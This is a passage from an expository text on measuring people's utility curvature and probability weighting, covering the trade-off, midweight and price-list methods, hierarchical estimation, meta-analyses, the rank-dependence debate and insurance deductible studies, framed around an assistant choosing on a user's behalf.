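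Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, added a second stage that measures the weights. After n steps, the experimenter takes a middle amount xᵢ and looks for the probability pᵢ at which the person finds xᵢ for sure exactly as good as a gamble on the two extremes, xₙ with probability pᵢ and otherwise x₀. This implies

u(xᵢ) = w(pᵢ)u(xₙ) + (1 − w(pᵢ))u(x₀)

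and therefore

w(pᵢ) = [u(xᵢ) − u(x₀)] / [u(xₙ) − u(x₀)] = i/n

The last step follows because the amounts are equally spaced. With four steps, the three middle amounts give the probabilities whose weights are exactly 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Bleichrodt and Pinto published a similar method for medical decisions in the same year.

Ann (u = √x, w(p) = p) and Ben (u = x, w(p) = p²) gave the same answers to every single-prize question. Suppose an experimenter runs the two stages with each of them, using p = 0.5, r = $36, R = $64 and x₀ = $100. Ann's first answer is $144, because 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Ben's is $184, because 0.25 × 184 + 0.75 × 36 = 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 64 = 73. The table shows the rest.

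| Position on the utility scale | Ann's amount | Ann's matching probability | Ben's amount | Ben's matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | – | $100 | – |
| 1/4 | $144 | 25% | $184 | 50% |
| 1/2 | $196 | 50% | $268 | 71% |
| 3/4 | $256 | 75% | $352 | 87% |
| 1 | $324 | – | $436 | – |

Ann's gaps grow from $44 to $68, while Ben's stay at $84. Ann's matching probabilities equal their weights, but Ben gives a 50% chance a weight of 1/4. Seven answers from each person are enough to show that Ann's caution comes from utility and Ben's from weighting.

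In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, participants imagined having one of two diseases and chose between two operations whose effect on survival depended on the disease. The sequence started at 6 years of life, and the average answers of the 41 people in the analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps widen from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so later years were worth less.

To test expected utility, Wakker and Deneffe also asked 20 people the kind of question that Abdellaoui would later use in his second stage, but about years of life. Under expected utility, the matching probabilities should have been 25%, 50% and 75%. The averages were 54%, 70% and 88%, which implies heavy underweighting under prospect theory. In a similar experiment about investments, the averages were 36%, 56% and 79%. Utility had about the same curvature for money as for years of life, so people's greater caution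 about life came mostly from weighting. However, all these choices were hypothetical.

### Methods that need fewer questions

Abdellaoui's procedure uses about half of its questions to measure utility. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) proposed the midweight method in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*. The method needs only three amounts, x₀, x₁ and x₂, equally spaced in utility. The experimenter first finds the probability p at which a person is indifferent between x₁ for sure and a gamble that pays x₂ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. That probability has a weight of 1/2.

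Suppose the probability with weight 1/2 is 62%. The experimenter next finds the chance of x₂, say 43%, that the person considers as good as a 62% chance of x₁, again with x₀ otherwise. Swapping the lottery on x₁ for the one on x₂ moves 43 percentage points up one step in utility, a gain of w(0.43), and the other 19 points down one step, a loss of w(0.62) − w(0.43). The steps are equal, so the gain and loss balance only if w(0.43) is half of w(0.62), or 1/4. The same procedure finds the probability whose weight is halfway between the weights of any two others. From n answers, van de Kuilen and Wakker obtain n − 2 points on the weighting curve, compared with (n − 1)/2 for the methods of Abdellaoui and of Bleichrodt and Pinto.

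The 62% and 43% are medians from their experiment with 64 students. The probabilities with weights of 1/8, 3/4 and 7/8 were 29%, 82% and 91%. The students therefore underweighted all these probabilities, even the smallest, and the curve was not an inverse-S. In a second experiment, 41 other students bet on the temperature in Eindhoven 11 days later, and their weights did follow an inverse-S when plotted against their own judged probabilities. Most studies find an inverse-S for stated odds as well, but van de Kuilen and Wakker call probability weighting "a volatile phenomenon" that depends on framing and on how it is measured. A delegate should therefore be slow to assume an inverse-S for someone whose weights nobody has measured.

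In *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999), Gonzalez and Wu collected a great deal of data from each of only ten people. For each person, they estimated the utility of every amount and the weight of every probability by finding the values that together best fitted all of that person's answers, without assuming a formula for either curve. Van de Kuilen and Wakker consider the results very reliable, but the method is too demanding for most uses.

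A quicker method has to assume something about utility. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, keep the probability p the same in every question about gains and find the certainty equivalents of several lotteries that pay x with probability p and otherwise y. If G is the certainty equivalent and δ = w(p), then

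u(G) = δ[u(x) − u(y)] + u(y)

The method assumes that u is a power function, which leaves only two unknowns, its exponent and δ. A second set of questions does the same for losses. One lottery that mixes a gain and a loss then determines λ, because the earlier questions have already determined the utilities and the weights. Without those questions, such a lottery couldn't determine λ, as the example with Ann and Ben showed. The procedure takes 10 to 12 certainty equivalents and about 15 minutes.

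The lower prize y was zero in four of the six lotteries for gains. If utility is a power function with exponent a, those four can reveal only δ^(1/a), for the same reason that single-prize choices reveal nothing about k. Only the other two lotteries can therefore separate utility from weighting. Both had a higher prize of €10,000, and their lower prizes were €6,000 and €8,000.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the method on 48 graduate students and analysed the answers of 47. The median utility exponent for gains was 0.86, and it did not differ significantly between questions that used a probability of 1/2 and questions that used 2/3. When they reanalysed the same answers under expected utility, the exponent was 0.80 with one probability and 0.53 with the other, so the apparent curvature of utility depended on the odds in the question. Median loss aversion was 2.61, but it ranged from 1.5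 to 5.5 across the middle half of the students.

Most surprisingly, they found that 59% of choices involving losses were risk seeking at a probability of 1/2, even though the median utility function for losses was slightly concave, which by itself produces risk aversion. Probability weighting explains this, because the median weight given to a probability of 1/2 was only 0.45. With the median exponent of 1.06 and no weighting, a 50% chance of losing €10,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about €5,200, so a person would pay more than the expected loss of €5,000 to avoid the gamble. With the median weight, the gamble is only as bad as a sure loss of about €4,700, so the person would rather gamble than lose €5,000 for sure.

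It is less clear that concave utility for losses is typical. By their estimates, 28 students had concave utility for losses and 19 had convex utility. The difference could be chance, and the losses were hypothetical. *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2009) found convex utility for losses in a much larger Dutch sample, although its questions were also hypothetical.

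### Why one number per person is not enough

Many studies summarise each person's risk attitude in a single number, usually the utility curvature that best fits their choices under expected utility. That number would capture most of the differences between people if those with more curved utility were also more pessimistic about probabilities. Qiu and Steiger (2009) tested for this correlation in *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes*.

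An experiment in Jena used the trade-off method and Abdellaoui's second stage to measure six steps of utility and five decision weights for each of 124 students. A computer found each point of indifference by offering a series of choices, so the students never had to name an amount. For the first step, it started with a range of 15 to 45 experimental units (20 units were worth €1). If eight choices narrowed the range to between 40 and 41, for example, it recorded 40.5. Each student made nearly a hundred choices in total.

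Most students in Qiu and Steiger's study had concave utility and most underweighted probabilities, but the rank correlation between the utility exponent and the exponent of the weighting function was only −0.04. Of the 119 students classified on both measures, 52 were cautious on both, with concave utility and pessimistic weights. Another 21 had convex utility, which favours risk, but pessimistic weights, and 14 had concave utility but optimistic weights.

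Two invented people illustrate what a single number would miss about these last two groups. Carl has u = x² and w(p) = p², and Dora has u = √x and w(p) = √p. In any lottery with one prize, the two components cancel exactly, so both people value a chance p of winning $x at its average payout and appear risk neutral. They differ when choosing between a sure $65 and a lottery that pays $100 with a 50% chance and $36 otherwise. The lottery is worth $59 to Carl, who takes the $65, and $78 to Dora, who takes the lottery. If a delegate treats weighting as an error and removes it, the lottery becomes worth $75 to Carl and $64 to Dora, and both choices reverse. A delegate that knew only that they were "risk neutral" could not predict their choices with or without the distortion.

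Measurement noise weakens correlations, so it could have hidden a modest relationship here. The outcomes were worth only about €1 to €5, and utility should be close to linear over such small amounts, so some of the measured differences in curvature are probably noise. Students also changed their answer 30% of the time when they faced one of the later choices in a series again. The published version of *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes* claims only that there is "no strong positive correlation", but that is enough to make a single number inadequate for describing a person's risk attitude.

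### What a price list measures

The most popular quick test of risk attitude is a list of ten choices that Holt and Laury introduced in 2002. Each row offers a choice between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both options, the chance of the higher payment is 10% in the first row and rises by ten percentage points per row. Most people start with A and switch to B further down, and researchers often use the row where they switch as a measure of utility curvature.

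Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?*, argue that the list is better suited to measuring probability weighting. A person chooses A when

w(p) / (1 − w(p)) < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)]

The right-hand side contains only two differences in utility and stays the same in every row, while the left-hand side changes from row to row. The list therefore varies the probabilities thoroughly but barely varies the amounts. Someone with linear utility switches at the fifth row if they don't weight probabilities, and at the sixth if they weight them according to Tversky and Kahneman's function with γ = 0.6. In the second case, a researcher who ignores weighting will conclude that the person's utility is concave.

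Drichoutis and Lusk designed a second list in which every probability is 50% and only the amounts change. It covers many more points on the utility function and involves only one decision weight, w(0.5). That weight does not cancel under cumulative prospect theory, so the list reduces but does not eliminate the confusion between utility and weighting.

They gave both lists to 100 students in Greece, at the original stakes and at five times those stakes, and dropped 16 students who failed a comprehension test. On the standard list, estimated utility curvature was indistinguishable from zero at both stakes, and weighting explained all of the apparent risk aversion. On the new list, significant curvature appeared at the higher stakes. So a researcher could have attributed the same students' caution to probability weighting or to utility curvature, depending on which list they used.

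A model that combined the curvature from the new list with the weighting from the standard one gave the students' actual choices in a third set a higher probability than a model based on either list alone. The advantage was small at low stakes and larger at high ones. But the combined model predicted about 83% of the choices correctly, no better than the standard list alone. The third set varied the probabilities and kept the amounts fixed, so it was a poor test of the curvature estimates. The students also switched back and forth more often on the new list, perhaps because the options in its early rows were nearly equal in value.

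### Errors, effort and gaming

The trade-off method uses each answer in the next question, so a mistake carries forward. Suppose Ann says $154 instead of $144 in the first question and makes no further mistakes. Her later amounts become about $208, $269 and $339 instead of $196, $256 and $324, and the error grows from $10 to $15. In the second stage, the error raises her matching probability for the first middle amount from 25% to about 29%, but the experimenter, who believes the steps are equal, still assigns it a weight of 1/4. Ann then appears to underweight probabilities, although she doesn't distort them. Van de Kuilen and Wakker measured each of their two utility steps twice and used the average to reduce this problem. The quicker method of Abdellaoui and colleagues avoids the problem because no lottery depends on an earlier certainty equivalent.

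Noise can distort group results too. Booij and colleagues ran both stages with members of a Dutch internet panel. In the version with smaller amounts, the average chain for gains was €100, €205, €319, €441, €576, €727 and €893, and the average matching probabilities for the five middle amounts were 32%, 41%, 53%, 63% and 75%. These probabilities should have weights of 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Booij and colleagues found the usual inverse-S when they fitted a model that allowed for errors in the answers, but the averages alone suggest the reverse, that people underweight small chances and overweight large ones. This is probably because answers cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end pull the average towards the middle.

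The questions are also hard. Of the 1,935 people who opened the Dutch survey, only 814 gave complete and consistent answers to the first stage for gains, and only 366 of those also did so for the second, even though the researchers allowed one inconsistency there. When Booij and colleagues adjusted for differences between those who remained and those who dropped out, the estimates changed little. But the method produced no usable weighting curve for most people in the sample, and an assistant acting for one particular person can't use someone else's curve instead.

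Finally, people can game questions that depend on their earlier answers. In Qiu and Steiger's experiment, a student who always chose option A, whatever they preferred, would push up the recorded amount and so raise the prizes in later questions, one of which the experimenters would pay out. Qiu and Steiger added two choices to each series that didn't depend on previous answers, to make the procedure harder to work out. Van de Kuilen and Wakker asked their participants afterwards how they had made their choices, and nobody mentioned noticing the link between questions. Students have little chance to discover the link in a single short session, but someone who uses the same assistant every day and sees how its offers change after each answer would have many more chances.

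## Statistical estimation of utility and weighting together

Chained questions need a patient person and a controlled setting. An assistant is more likely to have ordinary choices that its user made in no particular order, which statistical estimation can use. The analyst assumes one formula for utility and another for probability weighting, then searches for the parameters that best fit all the choices together. A careless answer has a limited effect on the estimates because no later question builds on it. However, the estimates depend on whether the assumed formulas are right.

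### From choices to a likelihood

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the formulas, for example u(x) = xᵃ for utility and Prelec's two-parameter function for weighting. For any trial values of the parameters, these give each option a value V.
2. Add a model of choice errors, because people don't always pick the option they value more. A common one is the Bradley-Terry formula with V/s as an option's score, where s sets the amount of noise.
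3. Write the likelihood L, the probability that the model gives to the choices the person actually made. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, so its logarithm is a sum: ln L = Σ ln P(choice made in question i).
4. Search for the parameter values that make L as large as possible.

Researchers vary the second step. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with the cumulative normal curve. *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes* (Richard, 2022) adds a "tremble", a small chance that a person picks at random regardless of the options, estimated at about 8% in Richard's data.

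### How curvature and weighting offset each other

Suppose a person considers two lotteries. The first pays $100 with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing, and they choose it over a sure $30 but not over a sure $45. The second pays $100 with a 50% chance and otherwise $50, and they choose it over a sure $65 but not over a sure $75. To keep the arithmetic simple, let V be an option's certainty equivalent and s be $5, so that an option worth $5 more than the alternative has a 73% chance of being chosen. The table compares three accounts of this person.

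| Utility exponent | Weight of a 50% chance | Value of $100 or nothing | Value of $100 or $50 | Likelihood of the four choices | Value of $100 or nothing without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | $37 | $69 | 0.352 | $50 |
| 0.88 | 0.42 | $37 | $70 | 0.356 | $45 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | $37 | $74 | 0.320 | $37 |

All the caution comes from weighting in the top row and from curvature in the bottom row, which is expected utility. The likelihood hardly changes between the rows. With forty answers in the same pattern, an exponent of 0.88 would make the data only about three times as probable as an exponent of 0.70 would, and 1.13 times as probable as an exponent of 1. But the differences in the last column matter a great deal for a delegate that removes weighting before it chooses. It would accept a sure $40 in place of the coin flip for $100 under the bottom row and refuse it under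 the other two.

The second lottery separates the three accounts in principle, but the valuations they predict differ by only about $5, which is no more than the noise in the person's answers. Useful questions are those for which the accounts' predictions differ by much more than the person's answers vary.

The error model can also hide the problem. Ann and Ben make identical choices between single-prize lotteries, so those choices shouldn't reveal a utility exponent. Many researchers, however, apply the noise to differences in V itself, which is measured in units of utility. Multiplying every amount by 100 then increases the gap between two options tenfold for Ann, whose utility is a square root, and a hundredfold for Ben, whose utility is linear. The model therefore implies that Ben's slips become rare much faster as stakes rise, and the search will return a definite exponent. Only an assumption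 about how slips depend on stakes separates the two people, and few analysts have checked it.

### What simulated people show about the questions

In a parameter-recovery study, researchers simulate choices by people with known parameters and check whether estimation recovers those parameters. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, simulated 300 people who each answered 200 randomly generated questions. A third had a utility exponent of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8. The estimates clustered tightly around the true values for people at 0.8 but scattered widely for people at 0.2.

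Sloman and colleagues compare the task to guessing the temperature from whether it is snowing. Frequent snow puts the temperature within a narrow range, but a week without snow fits 40°F as well as 100°F. In the same way, some exponents leave few traces in choices. At an exponent of 0.8, prizes of $100 and $50 have utilities of about 40 and 23. At 0.2 they have utilities of 2.5 and 2.2, and a small change in the exponent barely alters what the person is likely to choose. (This partly reflects the decision to give everyone the same amount of noise in units of utility.)

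When Sloman and colleagues picked the 200 questions most sensitive to exponents between 0.1 and 0.3, the estimates improved for simulated people with exponents of 0.2 and 0.5 but became slightly worse for those with an exponent of 0.8. Estimates of how strongly the weighting function bends were also more precise for people whose utility was closer to linear. No fixed questionnaire is therefore best for everyone, and an analyst can't tell which one suits a person without already knowing something about their preferences. Adaptive questioning, in which each answer guides the choice of the next question, avoids this problem but reintroduces the opportunity for gaming.

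Conditions in these simulations were favorable to the method, because the simulated people followed the analyst's formulas exactly and the analyst knew how noisy their choices were. Every lottery also had a single prize, so the choices alone did not determine the exponent, and the analyst could recover it only by assuming a one-parameter weighting function and an error model.

Estimating utility and weighting with fewer assumptions requires more data. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *All at Once!*, assume a formula for utility but estimate a separate weight for each probability. Their method needs at least five certainty equivalents per probability: two for gains, two for losses and one for a lottery that mixes the two. Nine probabilities therefore require at least 45, and an experimenter usually needs several choices to find each one.

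### Borrowing information from other people

Few people will answer that many questions, so researchers often estimate a whole group together. In a hierarchical model, each person has their own parameters, but the model treats these as draws from a population distribution whose centre and spread it also estimates. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources of information:

P(parameters | choices) ∝ P(choices | parameters) × P(parameters in the population)

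The first factor on the right is the likelihood. The second pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when their own answers are least informative. Suppose exponents in a population have a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one woman's answers alone give an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3. If both distributions are roughly normal, her own answers get a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1, and her estimate becomes 0.83. With nine times as many answers, her standard error would fall to 0.1 and her estimate to 0.64.

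Hierarchical estimation usually reduces the average error across a group. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers introduced the Bayesian version for prospect theory in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011). In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2018), Murphy and ten Brincke found that a version without Bayesian priors also makes individual estimates more reliable. However, Scheibehenne and Pachur tested people twice for *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation* (2015) and found that whether hierarchical estimates did better than separate ones depended on the measure of success. A delegate also has a different goal from a researcher studying a group. If the woman's exponent is 0.4, her assistant will treat her as nearly average until she has made a great many choices.

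Estimating each person separately has the opposite fault, because it can make noise look like differences between people. Richard examined this with data from an experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu at the Technical University of Moldova, in which 139 students and employees each made 70 choices between lotteries. One in three participants had a choice played for real money and earned more than half an average weekly salary. Richard fitted several hierarchical models to four-fifths of the choices and used them to predict the rest.

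| What the model lets differ between people | Held-out choices predicted | Log-likelihood of held-out choices |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and weighting | 71% | −1,066 |
| Weighting only | 71% | −1,064 |
| Elevation of the weighting function only | 70% | −1,082 |
| Utility only | 66% | −1,122 |
| Utility only, with no probability weighting | 63% | −1,279 |

Giving everyone the same utility function did not reduce predictive accuracy, but giving everyone the same weighting function reduced it considerably. Part of this difference arises because the weighting function has two parameters and the utility function has only one. But the model in which only elevation varies between people also has one free parameter per person, and it still predicts better than the model in which only utility varies. Richard concludes that people in this experiment differed in how they treated probabilities and hardly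 at all in how they valued money.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Elevation and curvature are hard to tell apart, so a model that lets only elevation vary can absorb real differences in curvature. Richard also argues that the models had nearly reached the ceiling, because participants who met the same question twice gave the same answer only about 70% of the time. But the ceiling is higher than that repeat rate. Someone who picks their preferred option 82% of the time will repeat a choice about 70% of the time, and a perfect model of that person would predict 82% of their choices. There could still be differences that 70 answers per person were too few to reveal.

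If Richard is right, though, a delegate that removed probability weighting would make the same choice for everyone in the same situation. Richard declines to recommend this, partly because economists disagree about whether weighting is irrational.

### What 812 estimates have in common

The largest collection of such estimates is the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues. It covers 166 papers, 812 sets of estimates and about 52,000 participants in 69 countries, although university samples supplied 80% of the estimates. It is itself a hierarchical model, with studies in place of people, and it pulls imprecise outliers towards the overall mean. The weighting function at its centre is

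w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where γ is likelihood sensitivity and δ is elevation. Imai and colleagues measure curvature as 1 minus the utility exponent, so linear utility has a curvature of 0 and the 1992 exponent of 0.88 becomes 0.12.

| Parameter | Average | 95% credible interval | Value with no distortion or curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility curvature, gains | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.36 | 0 |
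| Utility curvature, losses | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0 |
| Likelihood sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 1 |
| Elevation | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.02 | 1 |

On average, utility is concave for gains and convex for losses, and people respond too little to changes in probability but are neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. The curvature for gains is well above the 1992 figure. With the 1992 medians, whether the assistant should sell the share in the friend's company for $7,000 depended on whether weighting counted. With the new averages, the share is worth about $1,100 without weighting and $4,100 with it, so the assistant should sell in either case. The choice of published averages matters as much here as the choice between meanings of a "true" risk attitude. The $4,100 is also below the average payout of $5,000, so a person with these average parameters would not show the usual taste for long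 shots.

The narrow intervals are for the averages, and individual studies vary far more. Imai and colleagues recorded each study's method, incentives, participants, location and other features. Together these explained 49.5% of the variation in curvature but only 21.5% of the variation in likelihood sensitivity and 20.9% in elevation. Under their model, there is a 99% chance that a new study would find likelihood sensitivity below 1, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the study could easily find either optimism or pessimism.

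How the experimenter asked the questions was the strongest predictor, accounting for about 37% of the explained variation in curvature and 36% in sensitivity, but only 9% in elevation. Lists of sure amounts, which yield certainty equivalents, gave curvature estimates 0.25 lower and sensitivity estimates 0.17 lower than simple choices between two lotteries. If the lottery choices gave someone a utility exponent of 0.67, a shift of 0.25 would make it 0.92 and raise the share's value without weighting from about $1,100 to $3,900.

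Different kinds of study tend to use different methods, so these comparisons don't prove that the method causes the difference. Imai and colleagues point to an experiment by Bouchouicha and colleagues that presented identical choices in both formats and supports the view that the format affects likelihood sensitivity. Imai and colleagues suspect that much of the unexplained variation comes from how people process numbers, and later experiments have tested this idea.

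The meta-analysis also shows signs of the trade-off between parameters. Studies that estimated one parameter imprecisely tended to estimate the others imprecisely too, with correlations between the standard errors of 0.51 to 0.75. Tests showed little sign of publication bias in the curvature estimates. For sensitivity, the result depended on a few extreme estimates. The elevation estimates were clearly lopsided, but that may only be because elevation can't fall below zero.

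### Loss aversion and the reference point

Imai and colleagues left out loss aversion because Brown and colleagues had covered it in a separate meta-analysis, published in 2024. From 607 estimates in 150 articles, Brown and colleagues found an average λ of 1.96 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10), somewhat below the 1992 median of 2.25.

The meaning of a given λ depends on the rest of the model. Kpegli and colleagues applied their method to 62 median answers from the 1992 experiment. The utility exponents were 0.90 for gains and 1.07 for losses, so there was no sign of the convex utility for losses that Tversky and Kahneman had reported. The estimate of λ was 0.88, which would mean that the median student gave losses slightly less weight than gains.

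That figure is an artefact of the unit of money. When the two exponents differ, λ measures the weight of a one-unit loss relative to a one-unit gain, and this relative weight changes with the amount. The same estimates give a λ of 0.41 if the analyst records the amounts in cents and 1.89 if in hundreds of dollars. Kpegli and colleagues therefore forced the exponents to be equal, which gave an exponent of 0.98 and a λ of 1.75. The restriction makes λ meaningful but fits the data slightly worse. A delegate that uses a published λ without the exponents and the currency unit could get the person's attitude to losses badly wrong.

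Loss aversion also requires the person to see an outcome as a loss. Harrison and Swarthout tested this with 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students at Georgia State University. Each student made 100 choices, and the experimenters paid out one chosen at random. Net prizes reached $70 for the undergraduates and $750 for the MBA students. In some questions, the students first received an endowment and then chose between lotteries framed as losses from it. For example, someone who receives $70 and then loses $35 ends up with $35, the same as if they had won $35 from nothing. Cumulative prospect theory predicts that the framing will affect people's choices.

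Most students behaved as if they subtracted the loss from the endowment and considered only what they would take home. Rank-dependent utility, which keeps curved utility and rank-based probability weighting but drops the reference point and loss aversion, was the best single description of their choices. Cumulative prospect theory did better when students had earned the endowment than when the experimenters had given it to them. This suggests a limit to the result, since people may treat a gift from an experimenter differently from their own savings. It also means that an assistant can't apply the loss-aversion parameter λ until it knows what the person counts as a loss.

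### The dispute over rank dependence

Rank-based weighting did well in Harrison and Swarthout's comparison, but a more direct test found evidence against it. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, measured how decision weights change when an outcome's rank changes. For example, a lottery might pay $30 with a 40% chance, $24 with a 30% chance and $18 with a 30% chance. The experimenter raises the $24 to $29 and finds how much of the $18 the person would give up in exchange. The experimenter then repeats the question with $21 in place of the $30, which makes the $24 the highest outcome.

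The replacement makes $24 the best outcome instead of the middle one. Under the 1992 weighting function for gains, its weight rises from w(0.7) − w(0.4) ≈ 0.16 to w(0.3) ≈ 0.32, while the weight of the $18 stays at 0.47. The amount people will give up should therefore nearly double. Across questions of this kind, the amount was $4.34 before the change in rank and $4.32 after it. But when Bernheim and Sprenger changed the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the answers implied the usual strong distortion. Cumulative prospect theory can't explain both results, because the first requires the weighting function to be linear over a range where the second requires it to be curved.

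In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) reply that the experiment captured shortcuts rather than preferences. Participants answered 980 very similar questions with only a few dollars at stake. The easiest way to answer was to ignore the outcome that both options shared, and anyone who did that would give the same answer whatever that outcome's rank. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite earlier experiments that discouraged such shortcuts and found rank dependence, although one also found changes in weight that no version of the theory allows.

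Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, ran seven new versions of the experiment with 697 participants. They added training and visual displays, cut the number of decisions in most versions, multiplied the prizes by up to sixteen, and included questions with no shared outcome. Scaled to a $5 increase in the other outcome, the average amounts were $4.47 when the third outcome ranked worst, $4.34 when it ranked in the middle, and $4.39 when it ranked best.

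Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, objects that most of these versions enlarged the prizes but not the differences between the options, and only the differences give people a reason to think carefully. Only one version with real payments used a larger difference, $20. In that version the amounts did change with rank, but by about 15% in the opposite direction from what the inverse-S predicts. A single result of that size among many comparisons could be chance.

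Rank-based weights predict people's answers poorly in this type of question, and the dispute is mainly about why. The explanation matters more for deciding what a user really wants than for predicting the user's next quick choice, which may involve the same shortcuts. Bernheim and colleagues' alternative, in which weights don't depend on rank, has a serious fault because it can give a lottery with many similar prizes a higher value than any of those prizes. With the 1992 parameters, Wakker calculates a value of $6.90 for a lottery that never pays more than about $1. He accepts that some studies find rank-independent weights fit students' choices equally well when lotteries have no more than about four outcomes.

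The two formulas agree about lotteries with a single prize and diverge when there is a second one, which is exactly the kind of question an analyst needs to separate utility from weighting. Take a person with linear utility who gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and follows the rank-based rule. They value the lottery that pays $100 or $50 at 0.42 × 100 + 0.58 × 50 = $71. An analyst who knows the 0.42 but applies it to both prizes must solve

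0.42u(100) + 0.42u(50) = u(71)

and will find a utility exponent of about 1.8. This person now appears to love risk. A delegate that trusted the estimate and removed probability weighting would value an even chance of $100 at $68 instead of $50, and would turn down a sure $60 on the person's behalf. The reverse mistake is just as bad. If the person gives both prizes a weight of 0.42, they value the lottery at $63, and an analyst who assumes rank-based weights will find that no positive exponent fits.

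## Insurance and betting data: weighting or wrong beliefs?

The estimates so far come from experiments in which researchers designed the questions and stated the odds. The ordinary choices an assistant is likely to see, such as which insurance policy to buy or which horse to back, usually come without stated odds. The assistant can still use these choices to separate utility curvature from the weight a person gives to an event, but it can rarely tell whether an inflated weight comes from probability weighting or from a mistaken belief about the odds.

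### Deductible choices

In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues studied 4,170 households that first bought car and home policies from a large American insurer in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose three deductibles: one for car collisions, one for other damage to the car, such as theft or hail, and one for the home. The researchers could see every combination of premium and deductible on offer. They used only each household's first choices, because people may renew a policy without reconsidering it.

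They also had to estimate each household's chance of making a claim. They used more than 1.2 million yearly records for each of car and home insurance to estimate how claim rates depend on a household's characteristics, then adjusted each prediction for the claims the household made. The table compares the average saving from raising the deductible from $500 to $1,000 with the average cost of doing so, which is $500 times the average chance of a claim.

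| Coverage | Average chance of a claim | Premium saved per year | Expected extra cost per year | Households choosing $1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, collision | 6.9% | $41 | $35 | 6.7% |
| Car, other damage | 2.1% | $23 | $11 | 3.6% |
| Home | 8.4% | $74 | $42 | 17.5% |

At these averages, a well-informed household that didn't mind risk would always take the higher deductible, but few households did. Expected utility can explain this only if the utility function is extremely curved. Barseghyan and colleagues fitted the model to the data and estimated a coefficient of absolute risk aversion, r, which measures this curvature, of 0.0129. Someone with that coefficient at every level of wealth would refuse a coin flip that could lose them $54, however much they could win.

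The menus had more than two deductibles, which let the researchers separate curvature from distorted probabilities. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim, pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible, and would pay up to $50 more to reduce the deductible to $500. It might have linear utility and give the claim a weight of 10%, since 0.10 × $500 = $50. Or it might give the claim a weight of 5% and have an r of 0.00222. The two explanations predict different payments for a further reduction from $500 to $250. The household would pay up to $25 under the first but only $18.61 under the second, because with curved utility the last dollars of a large loss hurt the most.

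Households don't state the most they would pay, but premiums varied for reasons that probably have little to do with attitudes to risk, such as discounts and location. How choices change with the premium at a given claim probability reveals both r and the weight. Repeating this analysis at other claim probabilities traces out the weighting curve without assuming a standard formula for it.

The estimated weights were 8.3% for a 2% risk, 11.1% for a 5% risk and 15.6% for a 10% risk. Allowing for this distortion reduced r to 0.00064, a twentieth of the earlier figure. At a 5% risk, reducing the deductible from $1,000 to $500 would be worth $25 to a household with neither curvature nor distortion, $35 with curvature alone, $56 with distortion alone and $75 with both.

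The 1992 curve for losses gives weights of 6%, 11% and 17% for the same risks of 2%, 5% and 10%, so it matches the estimate at 5% but is steeper. Loss aversion fits less well. Ordinary loss aversion has no effect here, because every outcome is a loss. In a newer version, people feel a claim as a loss relative to what they expected. A risk μ then gets a weight of μ + Λμ(1 − μ), where Λ measures loss aversion. If Λ is large enough to produce 11.1% at a 5% risk, the formula gives only 4.5% at 2% and as much as 22% at 10%. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore rejected loss aversion as the sole explanation.

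These results describe households on average. In simulations with the estimated amount of noise, households picked the deductible they valued most only about half the time. An assistant can therefore infer little about one user's weights from that user's three deductibles.

Expected utility also explains insurance choices poorly when the stakes are larger. Collier and co-authors examined both deductibles and coverage limits, the most a policy will pay. Under expected utility, the median household would need a relative risk aversion of 108 to choose the deductible it did, and at least 112 to choose its limit. At 108, a person would refuse a coin flip that could lose them 1% of their wealth, whatever the prize. A model that allowed for distorted probabilities explained most households' decisions at both small and large stakes.

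### One price, two explanations

Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether households overweight risks they know or believe the risks are higher than they are. For example, two households with linear utility and a true claim risk of 5% would make the same insurance choices if one knew the risk but gave it a weight of 11%, while the other believed the risk was 11% and didn't distort it.

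| Most the household would pay | Knows 5%, weights it as 11% | Believes 11%, no weighting |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce the deductible from $1,000 to $500 | $55 | $55 |
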